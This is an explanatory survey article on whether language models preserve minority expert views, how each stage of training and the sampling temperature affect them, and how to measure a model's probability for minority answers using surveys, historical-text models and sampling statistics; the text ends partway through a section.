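# Whether language models keep minority expert views, and whether preference tuning removes them

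## What the question asks and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. People ask these models questions on which specialists disagree, such as what causes a disease or whether a policy works. On many of these questions, a few specialists hold a view that most of their colleagues reject, and occasionally they turn out to be right. A "minority expert view" is any position that fewer than half of the specialists in a field hold, whether it is right or wrong.

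Many people suspect that a language model still gives minority expert views some of the time after pretraining, that preference tuning, which makes the model agreeable to users, then removes them, and that something valuable is lost as a result. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others, and no published study seems to have tested all three on one model.

### Several answers to one prompt

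A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It adds one token, then uses the lengthened text to predict the next (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). At every step, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to one prompt.

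Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", have to be counted together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated each group's share. A second language model did the grouping when the answers were not plain numbers. This kind of share is also the one that matters for expert views, because a dissenter's choice of synonym doesn't change the view.

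Suppose a model answers a contested question with A in 90% of samples and with B, the minority expert view, in 10%. Someone who asks once will very likely see A, but asking ten times gives about a 65% chance of seeing B at least once.

Those odds also depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw without changing the model. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. If A and B are single tokens, a temperature of 2 raises B from 10% to 25%, a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to about 1%, and at zero B never appears.

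*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released every training stage. Most of its tests of the finished models used temperature 0.6 and a common rule that keeps only the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability. At that temperature, B drops to about 2.5%. If the software applies the 95% rule after the temperature, as it usually does, B is removed entirely without any further training.

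Raising the temperature is a poor remedy in longer text because it makes the choice of every token more random, not only those that decide between A and B. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At temperature 1.4, the stories became more varied but began to fill with non-words.

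### What each stage of training does

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that this objective pushes a model to give an answer about as often as the writers of the text gave it, which is the main reason to expect any B at all. They add that repeated passes over the same data, or cues in the wording, can disturb this match. The text also doesn't reflect how common each opinion is among people. Türkoğlu recounts an argument by Bender and colleagues that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that already dominate. This stage produces the base model, but a model with that label may have been trained on more than ordinary documents. Olmo 3's base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens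 of pretraining and then a further 100 billion that deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning. A tester who wants a model trained only on documents should check what its developer meant by "base".

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, keeps the next-token objective but changes the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of prompts and responses, from which the model learns to follow instructions and format its replies. Hired labelers wrote the examples for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million examples, many of which included reasoning generated by other models. If the examples lean towards A on a contested topic, imitation alone will move the model towards A. So comparing a base model with a finished chatbot cannot show that preference tuning caused the shift.

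Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Neither method inherently favours or penalizes minority views. What gets rewarded depends on who or what supplied the pairs, which varies widely. InstructGPT relied on about 40 labelers, most of them English-speaking. Anthropic (2023) published principles for choosing between responses. One favours the response that "reflects all sides of a situation" and another favours the one most grounded in facts, and these could conflict on questions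 where a minority of experts disagrees with the rest. Olmo 3's reasoning model used no rater at this stage. In each pair, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the raters' preferences with a program that checks, for example, whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards checked only accuracy and output format, and whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. While experts in a field still disagree, no program can mark B right or wrong, so any effect of this stage on minority expert views has to come indirectly from training on mathematics and code. In practice the stages also overlap. Olmo 3's last round of reinforcement learning added general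 chat, with a language model as judge, and that part looks a good deal like preference tuning.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The easiest claim to test is that a base model gives minority expert views some probability. The test requires a list of recorded disagreements, enough samples from the model, and a minimum probability that counts as "some". An answer with a 10% probability will probably appear in ten samples, but one with a 0.1% probability needs nearly 700 samples for an even chance of appearing once. People using the model would almost never see a view that rare, even though it is technically present.

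The claim that preference tuning removes minority expert views is causal, so testing it requires comparing the same model just before and just after that stage, under the same sampling settings. It also requires deciding what counts as removal. Suppose most experts hold view A and a minority holds view B. Tuning reduces the share of samples that give B as the final answer from 10% to almost none, but every reply now reads "most specialists hold A, though a minority argues for B". B has nearly disappeared from the final answers, yet someone who reads a single reply is more likely to learn about it than before.

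Minority answers are worth keeping only if they are right often enough and there is some way to tell which ones are right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering trivia and mathematics questions without writing out their reasoning were well calibrated, so when the most frequent answer made up 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. A DPO-tuned model they examined had largely lost this property. With that calibration, an answer given in 90% of samples is wrong roughly one time in ten, so the remaining answers together can be right at most that often. This figure may not carry over to contested expert questions, which mostly lack the answer keys that trivia questions have. If it did, a person who always took the most common answer would do far better than one who always took a minority answer. Minority answers would then be useful only with some further sign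 of when to trust them, or to someone who can easily test them. A laboratory can try ten unlikely ideas to find one that works, for example, but a patient choosing a drug cannot.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support or undermine the others. For example, tuning might well remove minority answers that were nearly all mistakes, and removing them would then be an improvement.

### A minority among whom?

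Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "minority", which can refer to a count of experts, of the people who wrote the training text, or of a model's own samples. These counts can differ. A theory with a handful of supporters in its field may fill thousands of web pages, and a judgement that nearly all professionals share may appear in only a few textbooks. An answer can be rare among a model's samples because few experts believe it, because few people wrote it down, or because the model made an arithmetic error. The term "minority answer" refers only to the count of samples and means an answer that a model gives less often than its most frequent one. In the 90/10 example, B is a minority answer and is also assumed to be a minority expert view. The example leaves open how common B is in the training text and how many specialists hold it, except that they are fewer than half.

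The clearest examples of text that contradicts expert views come from the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes the objectively best razor, to which models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. Lin and colleagues call these false answers imitative falsehoods because they are likely given the text a model learned from. *HalluLens*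 (2025), a benchmark of made-up answers, also describes these falsehoods as frequent in training data.

So the view that nearly every doctor holds about knuckles can be rare in a model's samples. On such a question, keeping the rare answers would mean keeping the medical consensus.

The evidence that text frequency causes these errors is indirect, because Lin and colleagues inferred it from how models behaved. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on the original questions, but better once the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. This is a decent argument, but part of it is out of date. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025 by the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models no longer do worse, apparently even among base models, though it leaves open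 how this would look when models write their own answers. A capable base model evidently need not repeat the most common claim in its training text, so the idea that pretraining copies the proportions of its sources is an approximation. The post also reports that chat models score well above base models of similar general ability, so post-training as a whole seems to move models towards the expert majority on popular misconceptions.

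TruthfulQA cannot directly test the suspicion about dissenters, because it covers misconceptions and does not record who in a field disagrees with whom. It also deliberately exaggerates the gap between experts and text. Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the questions by removing those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the benchmark shows that the gap exists but not how common it is. Their main score used temperature zero, which gives no credit for a true answer that would have appeared in one sample out of ten.

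The multiple-choice scores need even more careful interpretation. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The new version offers one true and one false answer, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two could still be told apart 68.9% of the time from features such as length and the number of negations. A model that has learned that debunking answers tend to contain "no" and "not" will score well on this test even if it doesn't know the facts.

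### When one answer is enough

Whether B's disappearance is a fault depends on what counts as a good set of answers, and Sorensen and colleagues give three standards. A model meets the first, Overton pluralism, if a single answer sets out all the reasonable positions (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable). It meets the second, steerable pluralism, if it can answer faithfully from a given perspective on request. It meets the third, distributional pluralism, if it gives each answer as often as a given population does.

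A model can meet one standard and fail another. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four options receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the responses. A model that picks the leading option 99% of the time fails the distributional standard badly. It could still meet the steerable standard if it argues well for any of the other three options when asked. A model that lists all four options in every reply meets the Overton standard, even though its replies never vary.

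The distributional standard must also specify a population. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that current methods reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users, and they tested this against survey respondents' answers. Specialists are a different population. If 30% of a field holds B, the base model in the example under-represents B before any tuning, and matching internet users perfectly might widen the gap.

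None of this calls for varied answers to a settled question. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority across backgrounds would accept it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population supports it. Only reasonable answers belong in the window. If a fifth of the public believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, a model that matches the public by telling a fifth of its users so misinforms them. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance for this reason, and suggest stating how much support each position has. Anthropic similarly asks its model Claude, in guidance on political topics, to give several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to be factually accurate on everything.

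Minority expert views often fall near the line between settled and open questions. If 95% of specialists agree, the question looks settled by headcount, and a dissenting view gets into the window only if the evidence for it is "suggestive", which is what the other 95% dispute. A model that answers A every time is behaving well if the question is settled and leaving something out if it is open. Its output distribution is the same in both cases, so someone has to classify the question first, using evidence from outside the model.

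## Choosing expert disagreements and deciding who was right

A tester needs a record of what specialists thought about a question to tell whether it is open. A usable test question has a count of how many experts held each position and a minority that includes people the rest of the field takes seriously. That is enough to test whether a model gives the minority view some probability and whether preference tuning removes it. Judging whether the minority was right also requires the disagreement to be resolved later, and many never are. When one is resolved, people tend to remember the dissenters who were right, and newer models have usually been trained on text describing the outcome.

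### Where the records come from

Philosophy has the largest existing record of expert disagreement. In the PhilPapers 2020 survey, 1,785 philosophers gave their views on 100 questions. About 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% theism, so theism is a minority view among philosophers overall. But most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, so the tester has to choose a population before calling either side the minority. On some questions, every position is a minority view because none reaches half.

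The survey has no answer key because philosophers have no agreed way to establish who is right on most of these questions. It could show that tuning cut the share of a model's samples supporting theism from 19% to 2%, but not whether the tuned model had become more accurate.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has polled a panel of prominent economists since 2011. Members respond to a statement, often about the effects of a policy, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. The center publishes each vote under the economist's name, so a tester can identify the dissenters. But the panel has only a few dozen members, so one vote can move a result by about two percentage points. The level of dissent also depends on whether "uncertain" votes count. If 60% agree, 35% are uncertain and 5% disagree, dissent could be 5% or 40%.

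Some economic claims can be checked, such as a prediction about next year's inflation. But a claim that a stimulus lowered unemployment compares the real economy with one without the stimulus, which nobody can observe.

Both organizations publish their results online, so a model may have been trained on the percentages as well as the arguments. Researchers should therefore ask models the questions directly, for example whether God exists rather than what philosophers think about it. They can also use questions from new Clark Center polls, whose results were published after older models were trained.

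When no poll of experts exists, researchers can count papers instead. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, did this for high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance at temperatures that the conventional theory cannot explain. They started with 179,538 papers from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A language model then scored each paper's support for nine proposed mechanisms from 0 to 5. By these scores, 5,446 papers gave some support to at least one mechanism, and they supported 1.79 mechanisms each on average. Magnetic fluctuations, lattice vibrations and interactions between electrons dominated, while bipolarons and plasmons had few papers.

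Cheng and colleagues warn that a mechanism with few papers is not necessarily wrong. It may not even be unpopular, because a paper count gives a prolific group more weight than many physicists who rarely write on the subject. Keeping only the most-cited papers may also discard some of the dissent a tester is looking for. The favoured mechanism depends on the material, so a theory might be a minority view for one family of superconductors and the standard view for another.

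None of these records is much help in deciding who was right. For that, a tester can turn to old disputes such as continental drift. As *Quantum Abduction* (2025) recounts, the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists thought continents stayed where they were, and many ridiculed the idea, especially because Wegener had no plausible mechanism. About half a century later, plate tectonics showed that he was right about the movement but wrong about its cause. Whether his answer counts as correct therefore depends on whether the test question is about continents moving or about what moves them. The share of geologists who agreed with him is also a guess, since no equivalent of the Clark Center was polling them.

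Disagreements in mathematics are settled much more clearly. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that frontier models recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Any mathematician who had doubted the conjecture was right. A tester would still need to know how many had doubted it before the counterexample appeared to use this case.

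### Telling a serious minority from a fringe

A survey's organizers decide whose opinion counts. Without a survey the tester has to decide, and the written record may not be much help.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a study of how gravitational-wave physicists decide whether a paper is worth studying. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among these physicists, sent a small group of them a paper arguing that the field's standard instruments, which send light through a vacuum, could not detect the waves as claimed. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists still recognized it as a fringe paper and chose not to study it further.

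They had never heard of the author, the journal or any similar article by the same person. The author had few scientific accomplishments, and the journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The style seemed off. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause physicists consider long dead. Collins also pointed to scientific training, which directs attention towards some journals and assumptions and away from others.

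None of these reasons identifies an error in the paper's argument. Collins and Thorne conclude that physicists make such judgements from tacit knowledge, which they acquire mostly by talking to one another in small groups that language models cannot join. Fringe work can look normal in print. Opponents of relativity run journals that most outsiders cannot tell from regular ones, and a preprint server named after the main physics server, spelt backwards.

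This argument is weaker for reasons such as an obscure journal, a thin publication record and a closed circle of citations, which all leave traces that a model could learn from. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgements from the statistics of written text, but they object that the same statistics would rule out every radical innovation, because a new idea is always rare at first. That seems right for a model that goes by frequency alone, but they did not test a model on the fringe paper. The human evidence is also thin, because it comes from one paper and a handful of physicists.

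Physicists sometimes examine an unlikely idea, particularly when it comes from someone they respect. For example, they considered Joe Weber's claim that another type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. Testers could therefore count a view as a serious minority view if the majority answered it in print while the dispute was still going on. This rule would exclude the paper that Collins sent round, but it would also exclude dissenters whom everyone wrongly ignored.

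### How often dissenters turn out to be right

Suppose that experts hold 1,000 minority views and 20 of them turn out to be correct. A book about misunderstood geniuses will draw its chapters from those 20. Its readers may conclude that minority views are usually right, when only 2% were. Any list of vindicated dissenters has the same problem, because it leaves out the dissenters who were wrong.

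In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a list of mavericks whom other scientists had supposedly ridiculed before accepting their work. Two of the entries described researchers whose superiors had only told them to stop. Alexander fully agreed with the list on two entries: astronomers had ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasma for about thirty years, and geologists had scorned Bretz's theory that a gigantic flood shaped part of Washington state. He gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who worked on black holes, and Ernst Chladni, who studied meteorites. The total was three out of ten, which Alexander summarized as "only a third". Most of the others had faced doubt only briefly, had kept their colleagues' respect or had belonged to a sizeable movement.

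The list contained only dissenters who turned out to be right, and Alexander was asking whether their colleagues had really scorned them, so this third doesn't measure how often dissenters are right. Some entries that didn't meet his standard are still good examples of minority expert views. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, didn't qualify as a lone maverick because a professor at Yale and other palaeontologists already thought so. A respectable minority held this view and later won over much of the field, which makes it a good test case for language models.

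Alexander also guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. If so, some of the disagreements the Clark Center recorded in its early years should be ready to score. But the guess is based on people who won recognition, so it leaves out anyone who was right and is still waiting for it.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often expert minorities turn out to be right. That would require a complete set of disagreements recorded before their outcomes were known, including those in which the majority was right. The Clark Center's poll archive is probably the best place to start. A researcher could take every poll since 2011 that included a checkable prediction and count how often the minority was right. The result would apply to economic forecasts and might not apply to scientific theories, such as those about dinosaurs. Disputes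 that end within fifteen years may also differ from longer ones.

A formula from Uzunoglu and colleagues shows how much the missing vindication rate matters. They assume that each statement on the "frontier", meaning those that existing knowledge makes plausible but doesn't settle, is true with a probability between α and β. If a model produces such statements, its ratio of true to false ones will be between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces one false statement for each true one. If the chance is 2%, it produces 49. The formula takes α and β as given, so it cannot supply a vindication rate.

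### Models that have read the outcome

A current model will answer yes when asked whether continents move, because its training text is full of plate tectonics. Wegener's position has become the majority view, so this answer doesn't show how models treat minority views. This problem is a form of contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the training data.

Hindsight also affects how models treat expert claims that turned out to be wrong. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models and model versions whether vaccines cause autism. All of them rejected the link, and many mentioned Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study and its retraction or exposure as fraudulent. The models had evidently learned that the study was discredited, so their answers cannot show how they would have treated Wakefield's claim in 1999.

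*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that instructions such as "answer as if it were 1920" do not reliably remove a model's later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. A model might never mention plate tectonics but still rate Wegener's fossil evidence as stronger than a geologist of 1920 would have.

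Another approach uses results that appeared after the model's training data ends. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests each model on discoveries published after its cutoff. A second model then checks the responses for the names of specific things that did not exist before the cutoff. A response that contains no names passes automatically, so this check can miss a model that has learned the gist of a result. Uzunoglu and colleagues also used data newer than their models, and counted a discovery only when a model produced the exact chemical formula or change to a DNA sequence.

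Neither study recorded what experts had expected, so neither shows whether a correct answer was a minority view. A tester could avoid this problem by polling specialists on open questions now, freezing a model, and waiting for the answers. The wait could be ten years if Alexander's guess is about right.

### Models trained only on old text

Testers would not have to wait to find out which experts were right if they used a model whose training text ends before a past dispute was settled. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.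 A tester could ask Talkie about continental drift and get an answer based on text from when most geologists still rejected it.

This works only if the training data contains no later text. Old books often carry modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, says the model sometimes answered questions from the 1950s correctly.

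For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, and built a new tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, from the historical text alone. *SciTBERT* (2026) explains that a tokenizer built on later text can give compact tokens to terms that became common only after the cutoff, which leaks information before training starts. Luo and colleagues then measured how probable descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were under historical models. Events after a model's cutoff were less probable, whereas a modern model showed little change over time. This is decent evidence that the cutoffs hold on average. A single misdated geology textbook could still spoil a question about geology, so a tester should check each dispute separately, for instance by asking the model about terms that scientists coined later.

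The models are also weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard library books and about 0.1% from Royal Society papers, so its training text may include little of what scientists argued about in journals. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to prepared answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. A tester should therefore probably give them Wegener's view and the majority's as prepared statements.

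Neither Talkie nor TypewriterLM allows a clean test of preference tuning. Levine and colleagues tuned Talkie with a form of DPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, rated how well the responses followed instructions. Sonnet's training data reflects the later acceptance of continental drift, which could have affected its ratings. TypewriterLM's developers avoided this problem by building its example responses almost entirely from words in the historical passages, but they used only supervised fine-tuning, so there is no preference-tuned version to compare. A clean test would need raters without knowledge of which experts turned out to be right. Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical base models as judges, which might meet this requirement.

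No published study seems to have tested whether models trained on historical text give any probability to minority theories that experts later accepted. Researchers have mostly tested whether such models can invent new theories. 张 describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900 and then prompted with observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. Given the photoelectric effect, it once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta, but it failed most of the time. These failures are little evidence about minority views, because inventing a theory that nobody has written down is much harder than keeping one that a few people have already published.

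The closest experiment is in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026). De Bernardis trained a very small model on general text after filtering out astronomy and references to the Earth's motion, then trained a second version further on astronomy from before Copernicus, with the same filtering of references to the Earth's motion. Another language model labeled 1,680 continuations from each version. The Earth moved in 8.3% of the first version's continuations and 5.7% of the second's, while 4.2% and 3.3% clearly asserted that it moves.

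De Bernardis attributes these statements to the model recombining patterns in the remaining text, but acknowledges that some indirect references may have survived the filter. Most of the output was only partly coherent, and it rarely supported the opposite view either. The second version clearly favoured an Earth-centred cosmos in just 1.9% of its continuations. For testers, these figures are mainly useful as a warning about noise. A small model's output can appear to support a view several percent of the time even when its developers have tried to remove that view from its training text. So if 5% of Talkie's samples supported continental drift, that alone would not show that it had learned the theory from Wegener's supporters.

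Talkie is still the better of the two models for that test. Wegener first published in German, so TypewriterLM's English corpus, which ends in 1913, probably contains almost nothing about drift. English-speaking geologists argued about drift throughout the 1920s, when Bretz was also arguing for the flood. Both cases come from lists of dissenters who were later proved right, so a fair test would add dissenters of similar standing who were wrong. Dayton Miller, a prominent American physicist, reported in the 1920s that experiments had detected the ether, a medium for light that relativity had made unnecessary. Most physicists correctly disagreed. If Talkie gave Miller's ether as much probability as Wegener's drift, it would be preserving minority views but showing no sign of favoring the correct ones.

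## Measuring how much probability a model gives a minority answer

Suppose a tester asks Talkie whether the continents have moved and reports that the model gives continental drift a probability of 5%. The tester could have read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", counted the answers in a few hundred samples, or asked the model what share of geologists believed in drift. These methods often give different figures. The last method measures the model's estimate of geologists' opinions, which may have little to do with how it answers the question itself.

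### Reading token probabilities

The method that takes the least compute is to list fixed options, such as "1. The continents have moved" and "2. The continents have stayed in place", and read the model's probability for each number as its next token. One pass through the model gives the distribution for that prompt with no sampling error. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for an option and divide by the total for all options. If "2" has a probability of 0.63, "1" has 0.07 and everything else has 0.30, the shares are 90% for "2" and 10% for "1".

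The division hides the remaining 0.30, which might include the first words of refusals or of answers that reject both options, so a tester should report it. The remainder is sometimes negligible. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that the option numbers received more than 99% of the probability on average in the open models they used to simulate survey respondents.

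Anyone who can download a model's weights can read all its token probabilities, but commercial interfaces are more restrictive. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option might get no probability, which is a particular problem for minority answers. Some interfaces return no probabilities, so Bang and colleagues had to work with the answers alone when they used GPT-6.1-Sol through OpenAI's Codex tool in October 2026.

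Token probabilities are also sensitive to the order and labels of the options. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses to political questions. They reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with labels such as "A" and "B". They then measured how well a model's answers agreed across these versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 using first-token probabilities, compared with 0.76 when the model wrote freely and its answer was then classified.

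A tester can reduce this problem by asking each question with the options in every order and averaging the results, but this won't help if the model mixes up what the labels mean. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether conclusions followed from a list of premises. When "B" stood for "supported" and "A" for the opposite, one order of the options almost perfectly reversed a 4-billion-parameter model's probabilities. A few control questions with obvious answers would reveal this kind of mix-up.

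A model may also favour one word whatever the question. In the same study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, although half were false. If a tester asked such a model "Is B true?" about each minority expert view on a list, it would appear to support them all. Asking about the majority view in the same words would reveal the bias, because the model would answer "yes" to that too.

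Finally, the first token may not reveal the answer. A reply might begin "My answer is", or a model might reason for several paragraphs before choosing. The probabilities of the options then depend on that reasoning, and another run might lead to a different conclusion. The tester has to average over many runs, so the method no longer saves much computation.

### Sampling answers and grouping them

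Repeated sampling, the method that Nakkiran and colleagues used, works with any model, including those that return only text. Each sample should come from a new conversation, because earlier answers in the same conversation can lead the model to repeat them or to give different ones. The model can write as it normally would, so this method comes closest to what users see.

Expert views are harder to group by meaning than short factual answers such as "Paris". For example, the answer "The continents have moved, but nobody knows why" matches Wegener's view on the movement but not on its cause. The tester should write rules for such cases before looking at the samples and, if a second model does the grouping, check some of its results by hand.

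The measurement also needs a rule for counting refusals. Suppose 100 samples contain 54 answers for A, 6 for B and 40 refusals. B has 6% of the samples but 10% of the answers. If tuning makes a model refuse more often, B can become rarer among the samples even though the ratio of B to A hasn't changed, so it is best to report both percentages. Forcing the model to choose an option removes the refusals from the data, but users would still get them.

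Other failures can look like refusals. Villuri and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model gave neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of 1,200 free-form replies. Its accuracy was 84.8% when they counted those replies as wrong, and 94.3% when they made it choose between the two words.

If every reply starts with an option number and the temperature is 1, sampling should give the same result as token probabilities, apart from chance. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on language questions that had divided human annotators, using 100 samples per question to match the number of annotators. For one version of Google's Flan-T5, the methods gave similar distances from the human answers, 0.258 and 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Stable Vicuna, token probabilities gave a distance of 0.328 and sampling gave 0.504. A gap that large suggests that many replies didn't start with a valid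 number, or that the sampling settings had changed the distribution. Researchers can check for such problems by running both methods on a few questions.

### How many samples are enough

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of n samples is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability of the answer | Chance of seeing it in 16 samples | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
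|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2.5% | 33% | 92% | 119 |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on B's probability when B never appears. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n for large n. So if B is missing from 300 samples, its probability is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Sixteen samples without B only show that its probability is below about 17%, which is weak evidence that the model has lost the view.

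Measuring B's share accurately takes more samples than seeing B once. If B's true probability is 10%, the estimate from 100 samples will usually fall between 4% and 16%. A tester needs about 430 samples from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% on a single question. A study with many questions can use fewer samples per question if the goal is only to estimate the average share of minority answers. Twenty samples on each of 200 questions give 4,000 answers, though the estimate for any one question will be rough.

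### Correcting for temperature

All these calculations use the probability at the temperature of the test. When a single token decides between A and B, with probabilities a and b at temperature 1, the probability of B at temperature T is:

b^(1/T) / (a^(1/T) + b^(1/T))

In the running example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6, the exponent 1/T is about 1.67, which turns 0.9 into 0.839 and 0.1 into 0.0215. B's share is then 0.0215 / (0.839 + 0.0215), the 2.5% given earlier. Its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples falls from about 81% to 33%, and the tester needs 119 samples instead of 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone who compared a base model at temperature 1 with a tuned model at 0.6 could easily blame tuning for this difference.

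The formula also works in reverse. Dividing B's share by A's gives the odds of B against A, and raising those odds to the power T gives the odds at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds are about 0.0257, and 0.0257^0.6 is about 0.11, or odds of one to nine, which correspond to the original 10% probability.

This correction works only if a single token determines the answer. Suppose that B's 10% is split equally between two tokens, perhaps because dissenters use two names for their theory. At a temperature of 0.6, the two tokens together get only 1.6%, because lowering the temperature reduces each small probability separately. A minority view that people express in many ways can therefore lose more probability than a view with a standard name. For longer answers, no simple formula recovers the original shares. The safest course is to sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely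 tokens, and then sample again with the settings that users get.

At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so the minority answer B would never appear, whether its probability was 40% or zero. The answers in a temperature-0 study therefore don't show how much probability the model gives B. Some temperature-0 studies get varied answers by using many different prompts or imagined respondents. This variation shows how the model reacts to different prompts, not how it divides its probability on any one of them.

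### Asking the model for the shares

A tester can also ask the model to state a percentage for each option, which needs no special access and takes only one reply. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with token probabilities and with asking the model to write 30 answers in a row, as if from 30 respondents. They tested models on political surveys, international surveys and people's interest in books, usually naming a group whose opinions the model should reproduce.

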